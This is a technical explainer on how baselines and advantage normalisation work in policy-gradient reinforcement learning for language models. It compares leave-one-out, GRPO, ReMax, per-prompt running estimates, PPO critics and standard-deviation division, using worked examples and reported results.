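To test whether wrong signs do harm, Kim trained Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using groups of eight responses and reversing the signs of a random fraction of the advantages. Final accuracy fell steadily as the fraction rose, and reversing 5% lowered it by about 4%. Wrong signs from a noisy group mean are probably less harmful than that, because they fall mainly on responses whose advantages are close to zero. Wrong signs from a large prompt offset may do more harm, because the offset also affects how strongly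 each response is pushed up or down.

More sampling reduces these errors, but slowly when responses are nearly equal. *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage* (2026) simulated groups of eight partial solutions and estimated each one's success rate by sampling continuations. When the true success rates were close together, even 512 continuations per partial solution gave less than a 50% chance of getting all eight signs right.

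### Lock-in on early samples

The policy generates its own training data, so an unlucky update also changes what it samples next. In the toy example, one draw of C, the worst response, raised its probability from 20% to 40% because its raw score, 0.8, was positive. A second draw would raise it to 58% and a third to 70%. The chance of three such draws in a row is 4.6%. After them, the policy would sample C most of the time and have fewer chances to learn that A and B score higher.

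A low baseline makes most multipliers positive, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat the responses it has just sampled, good or bad. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. A high baseline makes most multipliers negative, which moves probability towards responses the policy has not just sampled. Adding a positive offset to every score has the same effect as lowering the baseline.

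They separated this effect from variance by comparing baselines equally far above and below the minimum-variance one. Variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so both give equally noisy gradients. The test problem had three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, and the starting policy chose the best action less than 1% of the time. With the baseline 0.5 above the minimum-variance value, all 15 runs found the best action. With the baseline either 0.5 below that value or exactly at it, some runs settled on the action worth 0.7.

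These runs used the natural policy gradient, a variant of REINFORCE that, for a policy with one logit per action, divides the step by the probability of the sampled action. Rare actions therefore get very large updates, and updates to common actions do not shrink to zero as their probability approaches one. Chung and colleagues tested a two-action version with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, which is equivalent to rewards of 2 and 1 with no baseline. They ran 100 trials of 200 steps at each of three learning rates. The policy settled on the worse action in 5%, 14% and 22% of trials, from the lowest learning rate to the highest.

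They also proved that for some three-action problems the minimum-variance baseline can leave the policy permanently on an inferior action, while another baseline with higher variance leads to the best action with probability 1. The minimum-variance baseline can lie below the second-best reward, and then drawing the second-best action reinforces it. A baseline between the best and second-best rewards avoids this, because every update makes the best action more likely, whichever action the policy draws. This is a reason not to judge baselines by variance alone, but it doesn't give trainers a practical way to choose one, because they would rarely know where those two rewards lie.

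*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) shows that whether a policy commits to an action too fast depends on how quickly the combined probability of all the other actions shrinks as the policy keeps drawing that one. If this probability starts at 1/4 and halves after each draw, the chance that the policy never draws any of the others again is 58%. If it shrinks as 1/4, 1/5, 1/6 and so on, the chance of avoiding the others for 1,000 draws is 0.3%, and the chance of avoiding them forever is zero.

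They show that the natural policy gradient without a baseline fails this condition when all rewards are positive. Each repeated draw of an action adds at least a fixed amount to its logit, so the probability of the alternatives shrinks exponentially. With the policy's exact average reward as the baseline, the repeated action's advantage shrinks as its probability approaches one, because its own reward then makes up almost all of the average. The probability of the alternatives then falls no faster than $1/t$ after $t$ draws, so the policy eventually samples them again and, with a suitable learning rate, converges to the best action.

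The variance of the update is unbounded in either case, so lower variance cannot explain the difference. Convergence can also take a very long time. In one of the paper's simulations with 20 actions, the policy started with an 88% probability of choosing an action worth 0.95, when the best was worth 0.97, and took about 8 million steps to move away from that action.

Ordinary REINFORCE is less prone to permanent lock-in than the natural gradient. Its update to the sampled action's logit is multiplied by one minus that action's probability, so the update shrinks as the action becomes more likely. Chung and colleagues proved that, with two actions, REINFORCE converges to the better one for any bounded baseline. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proved convergence without a baseline for any number of actions, given a small enough constant learning rate. *Small steps no more*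 (2025) extended this to any constant learning rate, provided that no two actions have the same average reward. Verifier marks violate that condition whenever two different responses both always pass, but *Small steps no more* conjectures that the result still holds.

These guarantees all concern an unlimited number of steps and a policy with a separate parameter for each action. Language-model training has a limited number of steps. Chung and colleagues found that ordinary REINFORCE with a low baseline could also stay near an inferior action for a whole run, even though it would eventually have left. With a fixed training budget, the result is much the same as never leaving.

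There is some evidence of committal behaviour in language models too. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on different subsets of tokens. Entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's output is, fell most when training used only tokens with zero or positive advantages, and stayed high when it used only those with zero or negative advantages. A positive offset makes more of the multipliers positive, so it would probably reduce variety in a similar way. The experiment did not test this directly, because it selected tokens by sign and did not vary the baseline.

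## Choosing the baseline to subtract

To remove a prompt's offset, a trainer needs an estimate of the policy's average score on that prompt. Some estimates reuse scores the trainer already has, while others need extra responses or a second network. The table below applies the main choices to prompt A from the earlier example, whose four responses scored 0.8, 1.3, 1.7 and 2.2. The policy averages 1.5 on this prompt and 0.8 over all prompts. Some rows also use these assumed values: the policy's greedy response scores 1.6, a running estimate for this prompt is 1.4, a half-trained value model predicts 1.0, and the squared gradient length is 4 for the worst response and 1 for each of the others.

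| Baseline | Amount subtracted | Advantages | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all prompts | 0.8 | 0.0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.4 | none |
| Greedy response's score | 1.6 | −0.8, −0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | one more response per prompt |
| Mean of the other three | 1.73, 1.57, 1.43, 1.27 | −0.93, −0.27, 0.27, 0.93 | several responses per prompt |
| Mean of all four | 1.5 | −0.7, −0.2, 0.2, 0.7 | several responses per prompt |
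| Running estimate for the prompt | 1.4 | −0.6, −0.1, 0.3, 0.8 | a few responses per prompt before training |
| Gradient-weighted mean of the other three | 1.73, 1.18, 1.12, 1.03 | −0.93, 0.12, 0.58, 1.17 | each response's gradient length |
| Value model's prediction | 1.0 | −0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 1.2 | a second network to train |

Subtracting the mean over all prompts, the gradient-weighted mean or the half-trained value model's estimate raises the probability of the second response, even though that response's reward is below the policy's average.

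### One mean for all prompts

The cheapest baseline is the average of every score so far, which Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, write as

$$b = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} R(x_s, y_s)$$

where $S$ is the number of training steps. The trainer only has to keep a running total. This corrects a reward model whose scores all sit around −15, but it leaves the differences between prompts in place, and with them the wrong-sign rates of 20% to 30% estimated earlier.

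An average over the whole run also lags behind the policy. If the policy's average score climbs steadily from 1 to 3, the running mean at the end is 2, so a typical response gets a multiplier of +1. A baseline this low makes the policy more likely to repeat whatever it has just sampled. Using the current batch's mean removes the lag but not the prompt offsets.

### The greedy response

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *ReMax*, take the baseline from the policy's own output on the same prompt. The policy writes one response by sampling, as usual, and a second by choosing the most probable token at every step. The advantage is the difference between their scores:

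$$A(x,y) = R(x,y) - R(x,\hat y)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the second, greedy response. The prompt offset appears in both scores, so subtracting one from the other cancels it exactly. The expected gradient doesn't change, because $\hat y$ doesn't depend on which response the policy sampled.

ReMax needs one extra generation and one extra call to the reward model per prompt, and it does not train on the greedy response. Li and colleagues compared it with PPO, whose value model and its training state took up 46% of GPU memory for a 7-billion-parameter policy. ReMax avoided that memory use and ran about 1.6 times as fast. It also kept gradients far smaller than plain REINFORCE did when training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on dialogue data.

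The greedy response can be a poor baseline because its score may be well above or below the policy's average. With verifier marks, the baseline can only be 0 or 1. If the greedy response fails, the advantages equal the raw marks, and if it passes, each sampled pass gets 0 and each failure gets −1. In the two-response policy from the previous section, this baseline never gives lower variance than raw marks, and it gives higher variance whenever the success rate is above one half.

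### The other responses to the same prompt

A trainer who samples $G$ responses to each prompt can compare each one with the average of the rest:

$$A_i = R_i - b_i, \qquad b_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j$$

Kool, van Hoof and Welling proposed this leave-one-out baseline in 2019, and Ahmadian and colleagues applied it to RLHF. It removes prompt offsets exactly. Because $b_i$ doesn't depend on response $i$, subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The policy also trains on every response used to compute the baseline. With a fixed number of responses per step, however, sampling more per prompt means using fewer prompts.

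The wrong-sign formula shows how large a group needs to be. The average of $m$ other responses misses the policy's true average by an error with standard deviation $\sigma_q/\sqrt{m}$, where $\sigma_q$ is the spread of the policy's scores on the prompt. This error takes the place of the prompt offset in the earlier formula, so the probability of the right sign is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{\frac{m}{m+1}}$$

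When the baseline is the mean score of other responses to the same prompt, the advantage has the correct sign about 75% of the time with one other response, 85% with four, 89% with eight and 92% with sixteen. A global mean gave 65% in the earlier example, where the offsets between prompts varied twice as much as the scores within a prompt. The formula assumes normally distributed scores, so it applies to reward models but not to verifier marks.

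Ahmadian and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and on Anthropic's dialogue data, using policies of about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each model's output with the response in the dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained model won.

| Baseline | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, 4 responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
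| Leave-one-out, 2 responses | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| Running mean over all prompts | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO with a value model | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

Leave-one-out beat the running mean in every column, but its runs also used more responses at each step, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the baseline. PPO's result on dialogue with Llama may reflect that particular run more than value models in general, because the trained policy's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for leave-one-out with four responses.

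### The mean of the whole group

GRPO subtracts the mean of all $G$ scores, including the response's own. This is now routine for language models. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning after pretraining, explains it with groups of eight or sixteen responses.

Including a response in its own baseline seems to break the rule that a baseline must not depend on the response being scored. The damage is harmless, though. The group mean is $\bar R = \big(R_i + (G-1)\,b_i\big)/G$, so

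$$R_i - \bar R = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i - b_i)$$

*Le Critique* (2026) points out that every GRPO advantage is the leave-one-out advantage times the same constant. In the table at the start of this section, the constant is 3/4, and multiplying −0.93 and −0.27 by it gives −0.7 and −0.2.

*Dr. Kernel* (2026), a paper on training models to write GPU code, derives the same factor from the expected gradient. The other $G-1$ scores in the group mean contribute nothing on average, because they are independent of response $i$. Response $i$'s own score has weight $1/G$ in the mean, so subtracting the mean removes $1/G$ of the true gradient on average and leaves $(G-1)/G$ of it, pointing in the same direction.

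With groups of eight, the update shrinks by an eighth, and multiplying the learning rate by 8/7 restores it. The shrinkage matters more when group sizes differ, because a prompt with two responses loses half its gradient and one with sixteen loses only a sixteenth. It also makes a separate penalty for drifting from the starting model slightly stronger relative to the reward. The original GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, a separate decision that changes the relative weight of prompts.

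*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) identifies another bias, which appears if we look only at groups with at least one pass and one failure. In those groups, the expected group mean is

$$\frac{p - p^G}{1-(1-p)^G-p^G}$$

At a success rate of $p = 0.1$ with eight responses, the group mean averages 0.176 among groups with mixed marks. This is well above the true rate, so a rare pass gets less credit than it should. Groups with identical marks have zero advantages, and averaging over all groups, including those, still gives exactly $(G-1)/G$ of the true gradient.

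### A running estimate for each prompt

Sampling a group for every update isn't necessary if the trainer remembers how the policy did on the same prompt before. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, keep one estimate $\hat v(x)$ per prompt and generate one response each time the prompt comes up. The advantage is $R - \hat v(x)$, using the estimate from before this response, so the baseline remains independent of it. The trainer then moves the estimate towards the new mark:

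$$\hat v(x) \leftarrow \hat v(x) + \eta\,\big(R - \hat v(x)\big)$$

The step $\eta$ is larger when the policy has changed a lot since its last response to the prompt. Xu and Ding quantify that change with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. They limit $\eta$ so that the estimate has an effective memory of 8 to 25 responses. With a memory of 8, a passing response raises an estimate of 0.50 to 0.56.

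The tracker needs a starting value for each prompt, which Xu and Ding estimate by sampling eight responses to that prompt before training. Updating it after that takes almost no computation. Because the estimate comes from scores on the same prompt, it includes any prompt offset from the start, so subtracting the estimate removes the offset.

The usual failure is an out-of-date estimate. Suppose the policy's success rate on a prompt jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 between two visits. With a memory of 8, each visit closes an eighth of the remaining gap on average, so the estimate is only 0.49 after five visits. A prompt that comes up once per pass through the dataset may get only five visits in the whole run.

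Xu and Ding compared their tracker with GRPO by training Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a Python tool. Each batch had 2,048 responses. GRPO used eight responses to each of 256 prompts, while the tracker used one response to each of 2,048 prompts. On five competition benchmarks, the average accuracy of a single response was nearly the same, at 56.0% with the tracker and 55.7% with GRPO. Taking the most common answer out of 32 gave 63.8% with the tracker and 60.4% with GRPO.

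The better result in the second measure can't be attributed to the baseline alone, because the new method also rescaled advantages over the whole batch and chose prompts of medium difficulty more often. The ablations give better evidence of the baseline's effect. Removing the tracker but keeping the rescaling caused a large drop on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. Starting without the eight initial responses per prompt made early training unstable, and the run never fully caught up. Another method's baseline, computed once before training and then fixed, also did worse than the updated one.

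A group can't supply its baseline until its slowest response has finished, which is a problem when a model uses tools for many turns. Xu and Ding simulated this with 48 responses running at once. Assembling a batch of 24 took 486 seconds using complete groups and 112 seconds using whichever responses finished first. This more than fourfold speedup is an upper-end illustration, because the simulation included a few very slow responses. Always keeping the first responses to finish would also bias the training data towards short ones.

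### Weighting by gradient length

All the baselines so far estimate the policy's average score, which Xu and Ding describe as minimising variance. The average does so only in special cases, for example when every response's log-probability gradient has the same length. In general, the minimum-variance baseline gives more weight to the scores of responses with longer gradients, as in Chung and colleagues' rule.

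Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025), in *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, estimate this baseline from the other responses in a group:

$$b_i = \sum_{j\neq i} w_{ij} R_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\ell_j^2}{\sum_{k\neq i} \ell_k^2}$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the length of response $j$'s log-probability gradient, and the weights $w_{ij}$ sum to one. If the run includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, $R_j$ is the score minus that penalty. When all gradients have the same length, the formula becomes the ordinary leave-one-out mean.

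The trainer now needs the gradient length of every response separately, whereas ordinary training computes only the batch's total gradient. One response with a very long gradient can also dominate the baseline. In the table at the start, the worst response counts four times as much as the others and lowers the baseline for the second response to 1.18. The second response then gets a positive advantage although it is below average, so minimising variance does not guarantee that every advantage has the right sign.

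Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems with each baseline for up to 285 steps at a fixed learning rate. The last column gives the gradient's noise-to-signal ratio in units of 10,000. A lower ratio is better, and unlike raw variance, it doesn't change if a method scales all its gradients by the same factor.

| Method | AMC23 | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Noise-to-signal |
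|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 52.50 | 81.05 | 69.40 | 24.11 | 1.74 |
| ReMax | 45.00 | 82.41 | 70.80 | 24.55 | 1.63 |
| Leave-one-out | 47.50 | 83.93 | 70.60 | 23.81 | 1.67 |
| GRPO | 52.50 | 85.60 | 70.20 | 23.07 | 1.43 |
| Gradient-weighted | 55.00 | 85.90 | 71.80 | 25.74 | 1.34 |

The gradient-weighted baseline had the best result in every column. Its noise-to-signal ratio was 20% lower than plain leave-one-out's, the closest comparison because the two differ only in their weighting.

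The accuracy gains are harder to interpret. AMC23 has 40 problems, so the new baseline's 2.5-point lead over GRPO is one problem. Leave-one-out and GRPO subtract equivalent baselines, yet their accuracies differ by 5 points on AMC23 and 1.7 on GSM8K. These differences must come from GRPO's division by the standard deviation or from chance, and they are as large as most of the gains from the new baseline. Adding a learning rate that adapts to the noise raised three of the four accuracies further but lowered the one on OlympiadBench to 24.55.

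### A value model

PPO's value model, also called the critic, estimates the policy's expected score from the prompt and again after each token of the response, so PPO can give different tokens different advantages. But the trainer has to keep a second network of roughly the policy's size and train it alongside the policy. Ahmadian and colleagues count up to four models in memory at once: the policy, its starting version, the reward model and the critic.

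The effect of the critic's errors depends on how PPO uses its predictions. If PPO only subtracts the critic's prediction from the final score, a bad prediction adds noise but leaves the expected gradient correct. PPO can also replace part of the real outcome with the change in the critic's predictions from one token to the next. This lowers the variance, but the critic's errors then bias the update. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the mix, and at $\lambda = 1$ PPO uses the whole outcome. Ahmadian and colleagues tried values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and found that reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased.

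For Bradley-Terry scores there is a further difficulty, which Wu and colleagues proved as a theorem. Take two reward models, $r$ and $r' = r + \delta(x)$, that differ only by a prompt offset and so express the same preferences. In the simplest case, where a response is a single token, PPO's advantage is $r(x,y) - V(x)$, where $V$ is the critic's prediction. The two reward models give the same advantage only if

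$$V_{r'}(x) - V_r(x) = \delta(x)$$

But both runs start with the same critic, so this difference is zero at the first update and the whole offset passes into the advantage. PPO is therefore not invariant to prompt offsets. Until the critic learns them, they affect the policy's updates just as they would without a baseline.

How fast a critic can learn the offsets depends on how predictable they are. Hasanaliyev and colleagues' linear model explained roughly half the variation in average scores between new prompts. If the offsets vary twice as much as the scores within a prompt, removing half their variance lowers the wrong-sign rate only from 35% to 30%. A fine-tuned critic should predict better than a linear model on a ready-made embedding, but using a group of eight responses lowers the rate to about 12% without any learning.

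Wu and colleagues' own remedy was to replace the critic's prediction with the score of a second response. Their method, pairwise proximal policy optimisation (P3O), samples two responses to each prompt and, before clipping, follows the gradient

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)\big)$$

Any offset cancels in the first bracket. The update makes the better response more likely and the worse one less likely, in proportion to the gap between their scores. Without clipping, this is the leave-one-out method with $G = 2$.

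On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred P3O's responses to PPO's 57.0% of the time and to the starting model's 69.3% of the time. P3O also reached higher rewards than PPO for the same amount of drift from the starting model. These results date from 2023 and support the general approach more than P3O itself, because P3O also treats the whole response as one action, while PPO works token by token. Larger groups of responses have since replaced the single second response as the baseline.

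### When a critic is worth its cost

A critic that has learned to predict scores before PPO training begins avoids much of PPO's early trouble. Pan and colleagues tested this with ABC, a method in which an 8-billion-parameter critic predicts both the policy's average score on a problem and how much each token raises or lowers the expected score. They trained the critic on 8.2 million stored responses, which came from five Qwen3 models each answering 103,000 mathematics problems 16 times.

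A baseline that depends on the sampled tokens would normally bias the gradient. ABC avoids this by requiring the predicted token advantages $\hat A$ to average zero over the policy's choices at each position. For the first token $a_0$, the gradient estimate is

$$\Big(R - \hat V(x) - \sum_t \hat A_t\Big)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_0 \mid x) + \sum_a \hat A(x,a)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid x)$$

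The bracket contains the part of the score that the critic did not predict. Subtracting the advantages of later tokens does not change the estimate on average, because they are centred on zero. The second term corrects the bias from subtracting the first token's own advantage by adding that advantage back, averaged over every possible first token. The estimate is therefore correct on average however bad the critic is. If the critic is perfect, the bracket is zero and the noise from sampling the response disappears.

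The critic's predicted averages alone cut the variance of the first gradient step by about 30%. Adding the token advantages reduced it further for the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter policies, but not for the 1.7-billion-parameter one, probably because of a few extremely bad predictions.

Pan and colleagues then trained each policy for 100 steps and compared it with Dr. GRPO, which took about 6,000 steps. Average accuracy over 32 responses per problem was similar.

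| Policy size | MATH500, ABC | MATH500, Dr. GRPO | AMC23, ABC | AMC23, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 53.2 | 47.4 | 29.3 | 25.9 |
| 1.7 billion | 68.8 | 67.1 | 40.7 | 39.5 |
| 4 billion | 78.5 | 80.3 | 59.1 | 59.1 |

The sixtyfold difference in steps overstates the saving, because each ABC step averaged over 8,192 responses, 32 times as many as a Dr. GRPO step, and used ten times the learning rate. In total, ABC generated about 0.8 million new responses, about half as many as Dr. GRPO's 1.6 million. At 4 billion parameters, ABC also solved a smaller share of the problems at least once in 32 attempts: 82.5% compared with 90.0% on AMC23, and 30.0% compared with 43.3% on the 2026 AIME competition.

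The critic was trained on 8.2 million stored responses, far more than the training runs saved. Each run needed 0.8 million fewer new responses, so it would take about ten runs to make up for the stored ones, before counting the computation for the critic itself. Pan and colleagues did not compare total compute. A lab has much more to gain from this method if it already has the responses from earlier runs or will train many policies on the same problems.

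Pretraining the critic seems to matter a great deal. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, PPO had the noisiest gradients of the five methods. Even Pan and colleagues' pretrained critic was a poor substitute for real scores. When they trained the policy directly on the predicted advantages, it improved faster than ABC at first but then fell behind.

The group mean is hard to improve on for short tasks where sampling eight or sixteen responses per prompt takes little compute. A critic is more useful when a single attempt takes many minutes of tool use, when the trainer can't restart the same task several times, or when responses are so long that one score for the whole response gives little information about which steps helped. *Le Critique* also states that a critic may use any extra information that, given the text so far, is independent of the next token the policy samples. A reference solution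 meets that condition, so the critic can use it even though the policy doesn't see it.

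## Setting the size of the update

A baseline determines which responses become more or less likely, but the size of each change still depends on the grader's scale. Suppose four responses to one prompt score 0.8, 1.3, 1.7 and 2.2, and four responses to another score 0.79, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81. After subtracting each group's mean, the best response to the first prompt has an advantage of 0.7 and the best response to the second has 0.01, so the first is weighted seventy times as heavily in the update. Algorithms differ on whether to keep that ratio.

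### Why nearly equal scores teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define the reward variance of a prompt as the variance of the scores that the policy's own responses receive:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}[r(x,y')])^2\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two independent responses from the policy. A prompt offset has no effect because it cancels in the difference in the second form. Reward variance differs from the gradient variance in the earlier sections, because low reward variance means less to learn from rather than less noise.

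In the toy policy, which has one logit per response, the expected update to a response's logit is its probability times its advantage, $\pi A$. The update's squared length is $\sum \pi^2 A^2$, which cannot exceed $\sum \pi A^2$, the reward variance. So the expected update is never longer than the standard deviation of the scores. If we move the scores of responses A, B and C ten times closer to their average of 0.905, the reward model still ranks them perfectly, but the expected update shrinks to a tenth of its length.

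Razin and colleagues prove a version of this for language models. Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time needed to raise the policy's average reward on a prompt by $\gamma$. Then

$$t_\gamma = \Omega\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta(0)}}[r(x',y)]\big]^{-1/3}\Big)$$

$\Omega$ marks a lower bound up to factors that don't involve the variance, $\pi_{\theta(0)}$ is the starting policy, and the outer average runs over the training prompts. A thousandfold drop in average reward variance makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies whether we measure progress by the reward model or by the true reward it's meant to approximate. It also assumes exact gradients, so sampling noise doesn't cause the slowdown. The gradient starts small, and low variance keeps its rate of change small too, so it can't grow quickly.

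The bound does not include accuracy, the share of response pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. A second theorem, for policies with one logit per response, shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward. It also shows that training can raise the true reward quickly with a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly, provided that model scores one good response far above all others.

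To test this, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model as the true reward and trained five Bradley-Terry models on its preferences, varying how much of the data came from the policy's own responses. A sixth model kept the true ranking but moved the scores closer together. They normalised all the scores to a common scale, because multiplying every score by $c$ multiplies the variance by $c^2$.

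| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

A 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was then trained on each reward model, using the leave-one-out baseline. The true reward rose much more slowly with the squeezed reward model than with the less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, some imperfect reward models even worked better than training on the true reward itself, but with longer training their gains levelled off sooner and could reverse.

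After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in training reward and at 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Averaging variance with accuracy raised the correlation with true reward to 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of models, and among the five trained ones, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses fall together. The squeezed model is stronger evidence because it separates variance from accuracy.

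Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so no reward model is best for every policy. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama-3.2 models with four public reward models, and which one raised the true reward most depended on the starting policy. High variance alone wasn't enough to raise the true reward. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in the reward it assigned, but it was too inaccurate for those gains to carry over to the true reward.

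Multiplying all the scores by a constant enlarges the sampling noise along with the signal. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that this scaling did not change the trends.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO rescales each prompt separately. After subtracting the group mean, it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

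For verifier marks, the result depends only on the success rate. Marks of 0 and 1 with mean $p$ have standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so

$$A_{\text{pass}} = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = \frac{-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

At $p = 0.1$ the standard deviation is 0.3. A pass gets 0.9/0.3 = 3 and a failure gets −0.1/0.3 = −0.33.

| Success rate | Pass, mean only | Failure, mean only | Pass, divided | Failure, divided |
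|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 3 | −0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.33 | −3 |

In practice, the algorithm uses the group's observed pass rate in place of $p$. In a group of eight, the largest possible advantage is $\sqrt 7$, or about 2.65, which occurs when only one response passes. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore does not remove the bias that *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* describes, and a rare pass still gets an advantage smaller than $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ on average.

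Unlike verifier marks, reward-model scores can have an arbitrarily small spread without it being zero. The scores 0.79, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81 have a standard deviation of 0.0071, and dividing their distances from the mean by it gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a judge would prefer the best of these responses to the worst 50.5% of the time. The scores 0.8, 1.3, 1.7 and 2.2 raise that chance to 80%, but give advantages of −1.36, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.36. The best and worst responses therefore get a slightly stronger push in the first group, where there is almost no real difference between them.

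### Why dividing can help

Division makes the advantages independent of the reward model's units. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the advantages unchanged, so a trainer can swap one reward model for another without retuning the learning rate or the penalty for drifting from the starting model. *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that reward-model scores have no fixed bounds and that their range shifts during training, which makes some form of rescaling attractive.

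With verifier marks, division narrows the differences between prompts without removing them. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that when $k$ of $G$ responses pass, the update from that prompt is exactly

$$\sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average log-probability gradients of the passing and failing responses. Without division, the factor is $\sigma^2$. In a group of eight, an even split therefore has 2.3 times the factor of a group with one pass if the trainer only subtracts the mean, and 1.5 times if the trainer also divides.

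Optimisation theory also gives a reason to divide by the standard deviation of a prompt's marks. A standard rule is to take smaller steps where curvature, the rate at which a prompt's gradient changes as the parameters move, is high. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves, in a simplified model with one correct answer per question, that a prompt's curvature near the current parameters is at most a constant times this standard deviation. Dividing by it therefore gives each prompt a suitable step.

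Ge and colleagues compared three divisors on mathematics problems, always using the group mean as the baseline. The table gives final accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Divisor | GSM8K easy, 1.5B | GSM8K hard, 1.5B | MATH level 2, 1.5B | MATH training problems, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group standard deviation | 97.2 | 87.1 | 58.3 | 85.9 |
| Batch standard deviation | 96.1 | 85.3 | 55.7 | 85.4 |
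| None | 95.1 | 84.2 | 54.1 | 86.1 |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation worked better for the smaller model, even though all three methods used the learning rate that was best for the method without division. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the differences between methods were within the variation between runs. That model already solved 68% of those problems before training, so few prompts gave any signal, and the ones that did had similar success rates. On a harder training set, dividing by the group's standard deviation scored about 6 points higher than no division on AMC, a mathematics competition, but that comparison used one run per method.

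### Difficulty weighting and amplified noise

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) argues that dividing by the standard deviation changes what the policy is trained to achieve. Rewards vary little on very easy and very hard prompts, so dividing increases the weight of those prompts relative to prompts of medium difficulty. The paper's algorithm, Dr. GRPO, drops the division.

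When groups are large, GRPO divides the gradient of a prompt's success rate $p$ by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This gives the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, so GRPO maximises the average of that quantity instead of the average success rate. Raising a prompt's success rate from 5% to 10% then counts almost twice as much as raising another's from 50% to 55%. Going from 90% to 95% counts as much as going from 5% to 10%, which is harder to justify if the aim is to solve new problems.

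Bay and Yearick calculated the effect on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with success rates measured on Llama-3.1-8B. With very large groups, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% would account for 13.9% of the total gradient without division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%.

Dividing by $\sigma$ also had a benefit in the same simulation. After 150 steps, the quarter of prompts that started out hardest reached an average success rate of 0.99 with division and 0.88 without it. However, each simulated prompt had its own single parameter, so learning one prompt could not affect another. Division also at least doubles every update, because $\sigma$ never exceeds one half, and the larger steps may explain part of the gap.

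Groups with nearly all passes or nearly all failures are common. *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* (2026) tracked 512 prompts with eight responses each. Among groups with mixed marks, the share with a single pass or a single failure rose from 37% at the first step to 43% at step 60.

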